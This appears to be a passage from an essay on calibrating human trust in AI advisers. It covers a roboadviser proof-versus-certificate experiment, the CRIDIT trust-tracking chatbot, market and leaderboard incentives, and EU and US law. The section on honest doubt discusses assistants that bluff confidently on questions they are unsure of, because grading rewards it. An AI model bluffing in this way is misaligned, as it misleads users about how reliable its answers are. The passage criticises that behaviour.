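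Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether certification or formal verification affects ordinary users. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. A quarter had a human adviser. The rest had a program called FinBot, which came with no information about its quality, a certificate from the German testing organisation TÜV, or a statement about formal verification, described as proof that it worked correctly.

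| | No information | Certificate | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |
| How well people felt they understood the adviser (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed trust or the amount invested. Tausch and colleagues point to the higher median for the proof, but chance could easily account for the differences in investment. The one clear effect was that people who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better, though the experiment didn't check whether they did.

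Participants then read that, after five years, the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year, partly because of the market. They rated its dependability 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. This single outcome, which depended partly on luck, changed their opinion far more than a proof that covered every possible customer.

The experiment doesn't quite show that people ignore good evidence. Participants read that the certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", so leaving their trust unchanged was reasonable. The description of the proof wasn't precise about what had been proved. A proof that portfolios match customers' wishes also doesn't show whether the investments will make money, which is probably what people wanted to know. The money was imaginary too, so participants had little reason to weigh the details.

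A proof is an honest signal because nobody can produce a valid one for a false statement, however much computing they use. Tausch and colleagues suggest that proofs should be hard to misuse because they take so much computing, but by Számadó and colleagues' account of honest signals, the amount of computing isn't what matters. A proof protects only people who can run the checker. Anyone can copy the words "mathematically proven" onto a website, as they could any other badge, and a customer who sees only the words still has to trust whoever wrote them. Proofs are therefore most useful to professional buyers, such as a bank choosing an adviser for its customers, and Tausch and colleagues recommend aiming them at such people.

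For an assistant that answers open questions, no formula expresses "this answer is true", so a proof can cover only narrower properties. Mathematics is an exception, because a proof checker can confirm the answer itself.

### Adjusting trust during use

Some researchers want the product to correct its users' trust during use. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a chatbot that keeps two running estimates between 0 and 1. It estimates the user's trust from which answers the user accepts and how the user rates them, and the system's trustworthiness from events that an observer records, such as an error or a correction. When the estimates differ by more than a set amount, the chatbot shows a warning, and the observer may also prompt it to correct or explain an answer.

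Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 steps, while a researcher secretly inserted flaws into some answers. In 16 of 25 cases, people's estimated trust didn't change after a flaw. A fixed warning to check the output carefully did hardly better. When shown without an accompanying prompt, it left trust unchanged on 21 of the 26 steps where the chatbot judged that people trusted it too much. At the settings the researchers had chosen, the estimates of people's trust and of the chatbot's reliability were far enough apart to require action on 103 of the 144 steps, so the warning was not much more selective than a general disclaimer.

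The chatbot also started from a poor estimate of its own trustworthiness. It took its initial value, 0.925, from the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, while people's initial trust averaged 0.66. It therefore classed all 15 people as too distrustful before it had answered any questions, and its standard message for such people was that the system "performs well in general". But a general knowledge score doesn't show how well the chatbot will do on a particular hiring, financial or legal task.

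In all six cases where people seemed to trust the chatbot too much, corrections narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the program's estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. Further explanation narrowed the gap in one of four. The result for corrections is partly built in, because the program counts a correction as evidence of trustworthiness and raises its estimate. In three of the six cases, the user's trust also rose. The study had no control group, and a researcher chose when to step in, so it can't show that corrections help people trust the next answer appropriately. It is more useful as a record of how such a system can go wrong.

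### Why honest doubt is hard to sell

A developer that makes its assistant admit uncertainty may lose users to one that doesn't. Suppose the assistant that is right on 70 questions in 100 declines the 28 it would have hedged. It then gives 63 right answers and 9 wrong ones, while a rival with the same knowledge answers everything and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. If users notice only one wrong answer in ten, the rival seems to fail about 3 times in 100 and the honest assistant about 29 times, including the 28 questions it declined. Yet at the stakes used in the audit, the honest assistant gains its user an average of 0.36 per question, while the rival loses its user 0.20.

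Public tests add to the pressure. A developer that trains its model to decline questions it is unsure about falls on every leaderboard that still uses right-or-wrong grading, so no company has much reason to go first. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main tests changed, since a separate test for bluffing would have to compete with all the tests that reward it.

Labeling a doubtful answer as a guess loses fewer users than refusing to answer. Seven of the 28 doubtful answers are right, and a user who can look things up may find a guess a useful starting point. A guess helps only if users read the label correctly, which the audit also has to check. Customers who keep records of outcomes are the most likely to pay for an assistant that admits doubt, because they see the wrong answers that others miss.

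### What the law requires

Few legal rules deal directly with how confident an assistant sounds. Consumer law in the European Union and the United States forbids misleading commercial claims, and the EU also bans displaying a trust mark without authorisation. These rules cover a false claim to be "certified" or an invented "99% accurate", but much less clearly a confident tone, which makes no explicit claim about reliability. The European Commission has used a ban on deceptive interfaces against X, but that ban applies to online platforms, which publish what their users post, so it may not cover an assistant that answers one person in private.

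The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, it will also require the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions and to design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. Those duties don't apply yet, and the instructions go to the business that uses the system, so the applicant may never see them. None of these rules requires a company to find out how often its assistant's confident answers are right, or how often users think they are.
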